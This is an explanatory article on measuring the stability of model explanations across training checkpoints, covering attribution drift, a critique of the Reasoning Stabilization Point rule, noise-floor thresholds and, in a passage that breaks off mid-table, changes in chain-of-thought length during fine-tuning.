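# Stability of explanations across training: how to measure it and what it shows

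## What it means for an explanation to settle

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps until the outputs fit the training data. One full pass through that data is an epoch. The training program periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so a developer can later run the model exactly as it was after epoch 1 or epoch 4. After a model has learned from a large body of general text or images, a developer can fine-tune it, which means training it for a second, shorter round on labelled examples of one task.

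Developers, auditors and users often want to know why a model gave a particular output. There are many tools for explaining this, and most people apply them once, to the finished model. Applying the same tool to the same input at every checkpoint gives a series of explanations. These often change a good deal in the early epochs and much less afterwards, when the explanation can loosely be said to have settled. How informative this settling is depends on what other evidence there is about the explanation, and the question is harder to answer because papers use words such as "stable" and "reliable" for several different things.

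### Three kinds of explanation

In an invented example, a classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels "Two hours of dull dialogue, well acted" as negative at all three checkpoints.

| | After epoch 1 | After epoch 3 | After epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | negative | negative | negative |
| Attribution (three largest shares) | hours 0.31, dialogue 0.24, dull 0.13 | dull 0.52, well 0.17, hours 0.10 | dull 0.54, well 0.16, hours 0.10 |
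| Extracted rationale | "hours", "dialogue" | "dull dialogue" | "dull dialogue" |
| Generated rationale | "This sounds like a long film." | "The dialogue is dull." | "The dialogue is dull, though the acting is good." |

An attribution is a score, computed from outside the model, for how much a part of the input influenced the output. One common method, gradient×input, starts with the vector of numbers that represents each word in the model. It measures how sharply the label's score would respond to a small change in that vector, then multiplies the result by the vector. To make checkpoints comparable, *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) drops the plus and minus signs and divides each word's score by the total, so that the shares in a sentence add up to one. The numbers in the table are shares of this kind.

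An extracted rationale is a subset of the input that a model selects as evidence and passes to its predictor, which receives nothing else. After epoch 1, the predictor received only "hours" and "dialogue", which are weak evidence for a label, so its correct answer was probably luck.

A generated rationale consists of reasons the model writes in words, either before its answer (a chain of thought) or after it (a post-hoc explanation). The wording can keep changing while the reason stays the same, as between epochs 3 and 5 above. A list of important words that a model writes on request also counts as a generated rationale, even though every word comes from the input, because the model can make its prediction without using the list. Usage varies, however, and Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) count such lists as extractive rationales in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM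 Rationale*.

In practice the three rows of the table would come from differently built models, and even within one model two kinds of explanation can move in opposite directions. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for ten epochs on e-SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They compared its explanations with the words that human annotators had marked, a comparison in which choosing words at random scores 26.5. The score for gradient×input attributions rose from 44.6 to 49.2, while the score for the words the model named when prompted fell from 43.1 to 30.0. Anyone claiming that a model's explanation has settled or improved therefore has to specify which kind of explanation they mean.

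### Three meanings of "stability"

Stability across training time is the sense that matters most for someone with a folder of checkpoints. It concerns whether further training in a single run is still changing the explanations. Measuring it requires a probe set, a fixed set of inputs on which to compare explanations across checkpoints, so that any change must come from the model or from randomness in the explaining tool. Explanation drift is the average change from one checkpoint to the next. Because many tools sample at random, some drift appears even when the model has not changed, and the size of that drift is the noise floor. Strictly, an explanation has settled when its drift has stayed near the noise floor over several checkpoints.

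An explanation is stable across repeated runs if it would have come out the same had the developer trained the model again. Two runs can differ only in the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples, and still produce different models. An explanation can therefore settle completely during one run and rest on evidence that the model from the next run doesn't use. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) calls this kind of stability "consistency" and defines it as one minus the average distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, between the explanations that separately trained models of one architecture give for the same inputs. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, on the same 8,000 texts with 200 different seeds, selected models whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and correlated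 their explanations of the same text. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) also varies the developer's choice of training settings and examines whether the resulting explanations amount to one or to several.

Stability across small changes to the input means that an explanation still holds for inputs very close to the one it was made for, and measuring it takes only one checkpoint. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) state the requirement as "similar inputs should give rise to similar explanations". They write f(x) for the explanation of input x and search near x for the neighbour x′ that maximizes ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖. A large value means that a tiny edit to the input can change the explanation substantially. In one of their examples, two photographs of a dog look the same, and the classifier gives its chosen breed a probability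 of 0.7308 for one and 0.7307 for the other, yet the maps of influential pixels differ remarkably.

More stability is not always better. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by yes-or-no tests. The tree's first test sends inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 on one feature down different branches. The two inputs are nearly identical, but the tree may then use entirely different features for each, and correct explanations must differ too. The same applies during training. If the classifier really did move its weight from "hours" to "dull" between epochs 1 and 3, an attribution that stayed the same would have been wrong at one of those epochs.

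### Faithfulness, human alignment and reliability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually determined the output. Human alignment, which many authors call plausibility, is the degree to which an explanation matches the reasons people give for the same case. The standard reference for this distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It argues that researchers must evaluate the two separately and keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, since a person who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. It also argues for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as yes or no, because an explanation simplifies the model and will therefore be wrong about some inputs. No one has since found a way to measure faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of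 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes it as something researchers can assess only through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

The reliability of an explanation is how safely one can use it to predict the model's behaviour on new or edited inputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean stability. Its Explanation Reliability Index is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the expected change in the explanation under a small disturbance. One component of the index treats successive checkpoints and retraining with new seeds as the same kind of disturbance. A high score on the index is no evidence that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

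An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose that most negative reviews in the training data came from a website that prints the running time after each review, and most positive ones from a website that does not. The running time is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a good reason for it. Given "Two hours of dull dialogue, well acted (142 min)", the fine-tuned classifier outputs "negative" because of the bracket, but its rationale is that the dialogue is dull. It produces the same rationale at every checkpoint from epoch 3 onwards. The rationale has settled and matches what any human reader would offer, but it is unfaithful and misleading. A reader who relied on it would expect the answer to flip when an editor changes "dull" to "gripping", but the answer stays negative. (A model's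 counterfactual responsiveness is how often, after answering an input correctly, it changes its answer correctly when an edit changes the correct answer. This is a property of the model, not of the explanation.) An attribution with nearly all its weight on "142 min" would have been faithful and would have supported correct predictions about both changing the adjective and deleting the bracket, although no human annotator would have marked those words.

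An explanation can also be faithful without being reliable. A faithful account of the decision tree at 2.99 is a poor guide to the tree at 3.01. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful by definition but useless to a person trying to predict what the model will do.

### Four separate claims

A reader who sees a drift curve flatten out can easily slide from one of these claims to the next:

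1. The explanation has stopped changing.
2. It reflects what drives the output.
3. It matches the reasons people would give.
4. It predicts the model's behaviour on new inputs.

None of them follows from the one before without further evidence. To get from "stopped changing" to "reflects what drives the output", one would have to rule out explanations that are stable because they are empty. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that a tool giving the same explanation for every input, however wrong, would be perfectly stable. Sengupta and colleagues tested a similar constant explainer. It scored a perfect 1.0 for stability along a sequence of inputs, but the features it ranked highest had no predictive value (an R² of about zero, where 1 is perfect prediction). Gradient×input scored only about 0.21 for stability but 0.87 for predictive value. They conclude that stability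 is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, though even "necessary" looks too strong when their most useful explainer scored only 0.21 for stability.

A faithful explanation need not match human reasons either, as the running-time classifier shows. The mismatch is useful there because an auditor would discover the shortcut through it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are convincing but unfaithful. If a model forecasts that a defendant will reoffend, they think a judge who mistakes such an explanation for the model's reasoning may be in the worst position of all.

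To measure how well explanations support prediction, Chen and colleagues gave people a model's answer with its explanation and asked them to infer its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, for example, people will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions, these inferences were right about 80 per cent of the time, and chains of thought had no clear advantage over explanations written after the answer. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with how well it supported prediction (+0.012). The raters correlated with one another at +0.388, so noise in the ratings does not account for the result.

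Those models are old, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 newer models on cases such as patient records, using other language models as the predictors. Predictors that saw the explanation made 11 to 37 per cent fewer errors, although 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts and finds no such gain from the explanations of its two base models. Training those models to explain themselves helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones, because the explanations became confident and specific but were often wrong.

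Mayne and colleagues would reject a sharp line between the second claim and the fourth, since they consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior. This is a useful test because it yields a number and needs no access to the model's internals, but it is too broad as a definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn from it when to trust the model, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model used.

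### Why stability is still worth measuring

The best, if modest, reason to care about stability is that an explanation that is still changing describes only the checkpoint it was taken from. An auditor who examined the film-review classifier after epoch 1 would have filed a report about "hours" and "dialogue" that was out of date by epoch 3. Once drift is low, findings from one checkpoint at least apply to neighbouring checkpoints.

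The accuracy curve would not have warned the auditor either, since the classifier was right every time. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found the same thing in real networks. They trained three image classifiers on chest X-rays and compared a checkpoint from before the main layers were unfrozen with one from late in fine-tuning, using only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both checkpoints. For one network, ResNet50V2, the regions that the attribution method LayerCAM highlighted at the two checkpoints had an overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical regions. Some of that change may come from the method rather than the network, since InceptionV3 looked the most stable of the three under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 did under a second method, Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting add that their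 measures capture consistency, not clinical correctness.

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on film reviews and on a question-answering task, after deliberately giving 80 per cent of the training examples a marker word that revealed the label. The validation examples had no markers. The share of attribution on the marker peaked at about the epoch when drift became low, while validation accuracy stayed between roughly 84 and 91 per cent. Peak accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in his runs on clean data, but a developer with only the contaminated run could not have made that comparison. In this experiment, which covered five epochs, three seeds and one attribution method, the explanations settled at about the time when the models relied most on the marker.

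## Measuring change in attributions from checkpoint to checkpoint

Dhayalkar used a rule that estimates, from saved checkpoints, the epoch at which the explanations in that experiment settled. The rule needs no extra training, ran on a consumer graphics card and works with any explainer that scores the parts of an input. It also produces a useful drift curve. The epoch estimate is much less useful, because with the settings he chose, it is epoch 3 for nearly any ordinary run.

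### From checkpoints to a drift curve

The procedure has six steps, given here with Dhayalkar's own choices.

1. Fix a probe set P. He took 500 validation examples and used the same ones at every epoch and for every seed.
2. At each checkpoint t, compute an attribution Eₜ(x)ⱼ for every token j (a word or a piece of a word) in every input x. He used gradient×input, applied to the score of the correct label.
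3. Take absolute values and normalise them into shares: sₜ(x)ⱼ = |Eₜ(x)ⱼ| / (Σₖ |Eₜ(x)ₖ| + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. Compare each input's shares with those from the previous checkpoint: dₜ(x) = 1 − ρ(sₜ(x), sₜ₋₁(x)). Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both checkpoints put the tokens in the same order of importance, about 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.
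5. Average dₜ(x) over the probe set. The result, Dₜ, is the explanation drift at epoch t. The first value is D₂, since epoch 1 has no predecessor.
6. Pick a threshold τ and a window of w epochs. The Reasoning Stabilization Point (RSP) is the first epoch t at which the mean of w consecutive drifts, starting with Dₜ, is at most τ. With w = 2, as in his experiments, the condition is (Dₜ + Dₜ₊₁)/2 ≤ τ. He sets τ to the median of all the drifts in the run.

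The curve shows how much the explanations changed, but seeing what changed in them requires looking at the attributions themselves. *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach* (2026) argues more broadly for tools that compare consecutive checkpoints, for example to find out what changed inside a language model that began to discourage people from seeking timely medical help after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

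### Choices that change the number

Step 3 discards the direction of each token's influence. Under the definition in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a feature can contribute positively to an output or suppress it. In the film review from the previous section, "well" presumably counts against the label "negative". If further training turned it into equally strong evidence for that label, the absolute values would stay the same and the drift would be zero. Normalising also hides changes in the overall size of the attributions, because each token's share stays the same if every attribution doubles.

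Signed attributions can show differences that absolute values hide. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) follows a small convolutional network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes, using a list of numbers with one entry per prime. At every epoch it computes the average signed gradient for each class. The resulting maps are noise at epoch 1 but smooth by epoch 4. By then, the maps for the two classes are close to mirror images, and would look alike if absolute values were used. This opposition is expected when evidence for one class is evidence against the other.

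The similarity measure matters at least as much. Spearman correlation compares only the ranking of the tokens. Cosine similarity, which Dhayalkar mentions as a drop-in alternative, compares the shares themselves, so the largest ones affect the result most. The table below adds the remaining words of the film review, without punctuation marks, and uses invented numbers.

| | dull | well | hours | dialogue | acted | two | of | Rank drift from epoch 3 | Cosine drift from epoch 3 |
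|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | – |
| Epoch 5 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Epoch 5, alternative | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

In the first version of epoch 5, the shares of the three leading words barely change but the four minor words change places, so rank drift is high. In the alternative, "dull" loses more than half its share, but rank drift is zero because the order stays the same. Real inputs are usually longer than seven words, and many of their tokens may have shares close to zero, so a rank-based curve can track the order of tokens that hardly matter. Reporting both measures takes almost no extra work. Sengupta and colleagues recomputed their stability scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances and found that the ranking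 of explainers stayed nearly the same (a correlation of at least 0.92). That is reassuring about those three distances, but none of them is a rank measure, and a stable ranking of explainers doesn't guarantee that attributions will appear to settle at the same point in training under each measure.

Step 5 compares explanations input by input and then averages the results. If a developer averaged the attributions first, a feature that gained importance in half of the inputs and lost it in the other half could show no change. Even averaging after the comparison can hide unstable explanations in a single class, so Dhayalkar suggests computing a separate curve for each label.

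The choice of probe set can also affect the measured change. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* averages over the curves that the network currently assigns to a class, so the group can change between checkpoints and contribute to the apparent change in the map. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) has a different problem. It traces attributions through the later training of Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, on instruction-following tasks that the model failed at an early checkpoint. Any change in outcome on these tasks has to be an improvement, so the shifts in attribution will tend to look like corrections and may not be typical of other inputs.

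Dhayalkar explains the correct label, so when the model is wrong, the attribution concerns a label that the model did not choose. Explaining the predicted label instead would mix changes in the label being explained with changes in the attribution for a given label whenever the prediction flips. Elangovan and Ting avoid both problems by comparing only correctly classified chest X-rays. This excluded 924 of 3,354 test images, probably the harder ones, where explanations may well have been changing most.

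Drift also depends on how much training separates two checkpoints. Saving checkpoints every hundred steps instead of every epoch will usually reduce the drift between consecutive checkpoints, even if the explanations are no more stable. The Olmo study covers eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, one from preference training and three from reinforcement learning, and finds the largest shifts in the first stage. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how much training separates the checkpoints in each stage.

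Slow change in attributions is the other danger. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) tracked an image classifier through 200 epochs of training on images altered to fool it. For each class, they averaged an attribution vector over test images, then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of different classes. Similarity rose from epoch 70 to epoch 108, when the model was most robust, and had fallen substantially by epoch 200. They interpret the fall as the model no longer using features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

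They did not measure drift between successive epochs, and such comparisons could miss a trend like this. A share that moves steadily by half a percentage point per epoch would be hard to notice from one epoch to the next, but it would move by 46 points over those last 92 epochs. Such late movement is not inevitable, since the best and last checkpoints differed little when Wei and colleagues trained with softer labels supplied by a second model.

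### Dhayalkar's two experiments

Dhayalkar used two tasks: SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and QNLI, in which the model predicts whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. He fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM on each task for five epochs with three seeds, first on clean data and then on data with the planted markers, one for each label, described in the previous section.

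| Training data | Model and task | RSP (epoch) | Accuracy at RSP (%) | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | DistilBERT, SST-2 | 3.0 | 90.21 | 91.21 |
| Clean | DistilBERT, QNLI | 3.0 | 88.08 | 88.91 |
| Clean | MiniLM, SST-2 | 3.0 | 91.40 | 92.09 |
| Clean | MiniLM, QNLI | 3.0 | 91.16 | 91.39 |
| With markers | DistilBERT, SST-2 | 3.0 | 88.03 | 89.87 |
| With markers | DistilBERT, QNLI | 3.0 | 83.51 | 84.56 |
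| With markers | MiniLM, SST-2 | 3.0 | 89.68 | 90.63 |
| With markers | MiniLM, QNLI | 3.0 | 88.55 | 88.82 |

He reports that drift dropped early and then stayed low, and that accuracy changed only slightly after the RSP, with a peak 0.2 to 1.8 points higher than accuracy at the RSP. He takes this as evidence that attribution patterns become stable early in fine-tuning, by the time accuracy levels off or sooner. He gives the drift values only as plotted curves.

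For the second experiment he added another measure, the marker's share of the total attribution, averaged over 200 training examples that contained a marker:

Mₜ = average over marked examples x of the sum of sₜ(x)ⱼ over the marker's tokens j.

The peak described in the previous section is in Mₜ, the measure that exposed the shortcut. The drift curve contributed very little. The 500 probe inputs came from the clean validation set and contained no markers, so Dₜ could not detect attribution moving onto one. Mₜ detected the shift because Dhayalkar knew which word to look for. A developer who suspects a shortcut should add inputs that contain it to the probe set and track its share separately. A shortcut that nobody suspects would probably not show up in either measure.

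Dhayalkar also suggests that stopping near the RSP can preserve or improve performance on unfamiliar data. Neither experiment tests this properly. The second comes closest, because its validation data had no markers, but accuracy on that data at the RSP was 0.3 to 1.8 points below its peak.

### Why the answer was always epoch 3

An RSP of 3.0 in all eight settings looks like a strong regularity. It follows almost entirely from the rule.

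Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they fall steadily, their median is the mean of the middle two, so τ = (D₃ + D₄)/2. The window that starts at epoch 2 has the mean (D₂ + D₃)/2. This exceeds τ because D₂ is larger than D₄, so epoch 2 fails. The window that starts at epoch 3 has the mean (D₃ + D₄)/2, which equals τ exactly, so epoch 3 passes. The sizes of the drifts never enter the argument. Two invented runs show how little the RSP reveals:

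| D₂, D₃, D₄, D₅ | Threshold (median) | Mean of window from epoch 2 | Mean of window from epoch 3 | RSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 3 |

In the first run, the explanations have nearly stopped changing. In the second, the ranking of tokens by attribution at one epoch is only weakly related to the ranking at the next, right up to the end of training, yet both runs get the same date.

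The formula gives epoch 3 whenever D₂ is the largest of the four drifts and D₃ is not the smallest, even if the curve does not fall steadily. For a steadily falling curve, a window of three also gives epoch 3. Dhayalkar also describes the rule in words, as drift staying below the threshold for w consecutive epochs, which is stricter than his formula. On that reading, each drift in the window has to be below the threshold, and a steadily falling curve always gives epoch 4.

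Longer runs don't help, because a steadily falling curve reaches its median about halfway through. The RSP therefore lands near the middle of training however long training lasts, at epoch 6 of 10 or epoch 11 of 20. Doubling the length of a run would make the model's reasoning appear to take nearly twice as long to stabilise.

Dhayalkar chose the median to avoid tuning the threshold on unfamiliar data, which is a sensible aim. But a threshold taken from the run itself can only show that drift was lower later than earlier, so eight settings with three seeds each provide no independent evidence that explanations settle at epoch 3. The planted-marker result has the same problem. The marker's share did peak at around epoch 3 in these models, but the rule would have reported that the explanations settled then anyway.

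### A threshold from the noise floor

The obvious fix is an absolute threshold, which doesn't move with the curve. A starting point for setting it is the noise floor, the drift measured when the model has not changed. This can be estimated by running the explainer twice on the probe set at the same checkpoint, with fresh random draws each time, and applying steps 3 to 5 to the results. About twenty repeats will show both the average and the spread. This matters most for explainers that use random sampling. In the experiments by Sengupta and colleagues, permutation importance shuffles each feature ten times to measure how much the predictions get worse, and ten different shuffles would give somewhat different scores.

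Suppose the repeats average 0.04. The developer sets the threshold at twice that, 0.08, and requires both drifts in a window of two to stay at or below it. The first invented run now settles at epoch 4, with drifts of 0.08 and 0.05. The second never settles, which is correct. A window of two is still short, and a longer run would allow a stricter one.

*Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) has a control of this sort. It measures how much explanations change when a deployed image model adjusts itself to new data, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. The control, a model that makes no adjustment, scores 1.000, so the explainer adds no visible noise, and the score of 0.786 for an adjustment method called BN-Adapt reflects a real change. Explanations can also stay the same while predictions get much worse. Another method, T3A, scores 1.000 but lowers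 the model's AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates the classes, by 0.134.

Gradient×input also gives identical scores on every repeat if dropout, the random disabling of units during training, is turned off. Its floor is then zero apart from rounding, and drift will hardly ever fall that low while the model is still learning. The developer therefore has to choose and state a tolerance, such as the drift at which the top-ranked token changes in one probe input out of twenty. This tolerance is a judgement about how much change matters, and it stays the same if the run gets longer. Resampling the probe inputs also shows how much Dₜ depends on the examples chosen, which is useful when Dₜ stays close to the threshold.

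Low drift is worthless if the explainer hardly responds to the model. Elangovan and Ting recall a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that guided backpropagation, an attribution method for images, acts as an edge detector regardless of the model's parameters. Comparing the final model with a copy whose parameters are random should expose the problem, because a working explainer ought to show large drift there. (Whether an explainer that passes this check is also faithful requires separate tests.)

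Successive comparisons can still miss slow movement, so a second curve should compare every checkpoint with the last one:

Lₜ = average over the probe set of 1 − ρ(sₜ(x), s_T(x)), where T is the last epoch.

If explanations move slowly in one direction, Dₜ can look settled while Lₜ remains high until late in the run. If they fluctuate around a fixed pattern, both curves stay above the floor and Lₜ shows no trend. Lₜ is zero at the last checkpoint by definition, so it is evidence of stability only if it falls to the threshold well before the end of training and stays there.

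There is also no special reason to trust the last checkpoint. In the adversarial training run of Wei and colleagues, it came 92 epochs after the most robust one. Both curves will also flatten in any run whose parameters stop changing, for example because the learning rate has fallen to nearly zero, whether or not the model relies on good evidence.

### Verdicts that depend on the explainer

An absolute threshold still applies to only one explainer. Dhayalkar acknowledges in his limitations that other attribution methods may give different drift curves. Two groups working with images have compared explainers on networks during training.

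In *Identifying Trends in Feature Attributions during Training of Neural Networks*, a slide presentation from LMU Munich, Terzieva, Muschalik and colleagues used two image datasets, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, and two explainers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels. Grad-CAM makes a coarser heatmap from the feature maps inside a convolutional network, weighting each by its average gradient. The researchers reduced the attributions to two numbers, the norm (overall size) and the entropy (how widely the attribution is spread), and correlated these with the model's performance over training.

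They conclude that uncertainty about the attribution values decreases during training. For Grad-CAM, however, they describe the values as "very volatile" and report no significant results. Whether they found a trend therefore depended on whether they used LRP or Grad-CAM. They also found that how the norm and entropy changed during training was independent of how well the network generalised, so a tidier map does not indicate a better model.

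The norm and the entropy are poor evidence that attributions have settled, because each is computed from a single checkpoint's map. If "hours" and "dull" swapped shares between two checkpoints, neither number would change.

*When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) does compare maps with each other. It defines "semantic drift" as a systematic change in attributions between the first stage of training, when only the final layer is trained, and full fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting's later position paper, introduced in the previous section, gives the details. The networks sorted X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The two checkpoints came from epochs 8 and 19 of 20. Elangovan and Ting kept the parts of each heatmap above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, then divided the area the two regions share by the area that either one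 covers. They also correlated the two full heatmaps.

| | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

They stress that the most stable network by overlap changes with the explainer, as the previous section mentioned. LayerCAM weights each location in a feature map by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ sets its weights from higher-order gradients. A more awkward result, which they don't discuss, is that correlation ranks the three networks in exactly the opposite order to overlap under both explainers. ResNet50V2, which they describe as universally unstable, is the most stable of the three by correlation. One possible reason is that a large highlighted region can overlap well with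 another even when the pattern inside it has changed. The choice of similarity measure affected the ranking at least as much as the choice of explainer.

The change of leader is also more fragile than it looks. The overlap figures are weighted averages in which tuberculosis has a weight of 0.528, more than the other four classes together, though it accounts for only 141 of the 3,354 test images. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM comes entirely from that class. Without it, and with the other weights unchanged, DenseNet201 is marginally ahead, by 0.79 to 0.78. The paired tests, which appear to count every image equally, give InceptionV3 a lead of only 0.019, an effect the paper classes as negligible. Pneumonia is the only class for which the order of the two networks depends on the explainer.

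The choice of explainer does change how stable InceptionV3 looks, but it makes almost no difference for DenseNet201. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 under LayerCAM and 0.404 under Grad-CAM++. For one such image that Elangovan and Ting reproduce, the overlap is 0.949 under LayerCAM and 0.071 under Grad-CAM++, so LayerCAM shows nearly the same evidence before and after fine-tuning, while Grad-CAM++ shows almost entirely different evidence. They hypothesize that the network's parallel pathways are the cause.

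The study measures change only between two distant checkpoints, chosen to make the contrast as large as possible, so it cannot show whether the explanations had settled by epoch 19. Checkpoints were saved at every epoch, so the study could have included a drift curve for each explainer.

Sengupta and colleagues cover more explainers, with mixed success. Their checkpoint score, ERI-M, applies the index from the previous section to changes between checkpoints. It is usually averaged over the whole run, so it cannot show when the explanations settled. On a small synthetic problem with known causes, ERI-M was 0.98 for integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and 0.90 for SHAP (which divides credit by a rule from game theory). Random attributions scored 0.68, so zero is not the baseline for such an index.

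The results on real data are harder to use. The table of checkpoint drift reports less drift for random attributions than for integrated gradients on two of three datasets, and a drift of −0.29 for SHAP on one, although a distance cannot be negative. The entries look more like similarities mislabeled as drift, and they can't show which explainer drifts least.

Elangovan and Ting recommend reporting stability under at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations. The two methods they use are closely related, since both build heatmaps from gradients in the same layer. A method that deletes or alters parts of the input would be a stronger second check. Each explainer needs its own noise floor and threshold, because a drift of 0.08 may be mostly sampling noise for one and a real change for another. If drift falls below the threshold for only one explainer, the developer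 can report that the attributions have settled, but should name the explainer.

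## How the length and content of written reasoning change during training

A developer can compare two attributions for the same sentence word by word because they contain the same number of scores. Chains of thought are harder to compare, since two of them for the same problem can differ tenfold in length and share hardly a sentence, even if both come from the same checkpoint. The easiest thing to compare is the number of tokens. In some recent training runs, this number rose sharply, fell and then levelled off. That could mean the explanations were stabilizing, but length can also level off for other reasons, such as a limit on how much the model may write.

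### Measuring text that varies from sample to sample

The probe set works as it does for attributions, but one response per input is not enough because language models normally pick each token at random from a range of likely ones. A developer should draw several responses to every input at every checkpoint, with the same prompt, length limit and sampling temperature (which controls how random the choices are).

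The median and spread of response lengths are safer measures than the mean. If nine responses have 2,000 tokens each and the tenth repeats itself until it reaches a 32,000-token limit, the mean is 5,000 but the median is still 2,000. The share of responses that reach the limit is worth plotting separately, since it is unknown how long they would have become.

Length also needs to be measured separately for correct and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers average 5,000 tokens and wrong ones 20,000 at every checkpoint. If accuracy rises from 40 to 70 per cent, the overall mean falls from 14,000 to 9,500 tokens, although neither kind of answer has become shorter.

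A developer can measure changes in content by counting particular moves, such as backtracking ("wait, that's wrong") and self-checking ("let me verify"). Recording both the rate per 1,000 tokens and the total per response is useful because one can rise while the other falls when response length changes.

Counting moves still doesn't show whether the model gives the same reasons as before. That takes a measure of similarity between two rationales and a noise floor, which here comes from comparing samples from a single checkpoint. Let Sₜ be the average similarity of two responses to the same input from checkpoint t, and Cₜ the average similarity of one response from checkpoint t and one from checkpoint t − 1. The change in content beyond sampling noise is then

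Gₜ = (Sₜ + Sₜ₋₁)/2 − Cₜ.

For the film-review classifier, similarity could be how often two rationales name the same main reason. Suppose two samples from the checkpoint after epoch 1 agree 50 per cent of the time, two from the checkpoint after epoch 3 agree 90 per cent of the time, and samples from different checkpoints agree 20 per cent of the time. Then G is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, a large change. If samples from epochs 3 and 5 agree 89 per cent of the time, and samples within each epoch agree 90 per cent of the time, G is 0.01, so nearly all of the 11 per cent disagreement between those checkpoints is sampling noise.

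### A surge within the first epoch

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, measured length and accuracy at eight checkpoints of each of their main runs. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token. They trained on 20,480 mathematics problems, each with one long solution written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only solutions with the correct final answer. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no earlier instruction tuning, for eight epochs of 80 steps each.

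The table gives accuracy and mean response length in thousands of tokens, averaged over three seeds. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of mathematics problems, with those in AIME24 at competition level. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level science. The training data included neither subject.

| Step (epoch) | MATH500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
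| 0 | 77.8%, 1.1k | 14.7%, 3.9k | 37.5%, 0.8k | 41.8%, 1.0k |
| 10 (⅛) | 79.3%, 1.3k | 13.7%, 5.4k | 38.0%, 0.9k | 42.1%, 1.3k |
| 20 (¼) | 68.2%, 22.7k | 24.3%, 25.3k | 15.5%, 14.7k | 29.3%, 23.3k |
| 40 (½) | 88.1%, 7.3k | 39.1%, 23.2k | 38.6%, 21.4k | 40.3%, 19.2k |
| 80 (1) | 90.6%, 6.7k | 48.3%, 20.1k | 42.0%, 18.8k | 46.1%, 17.0k |
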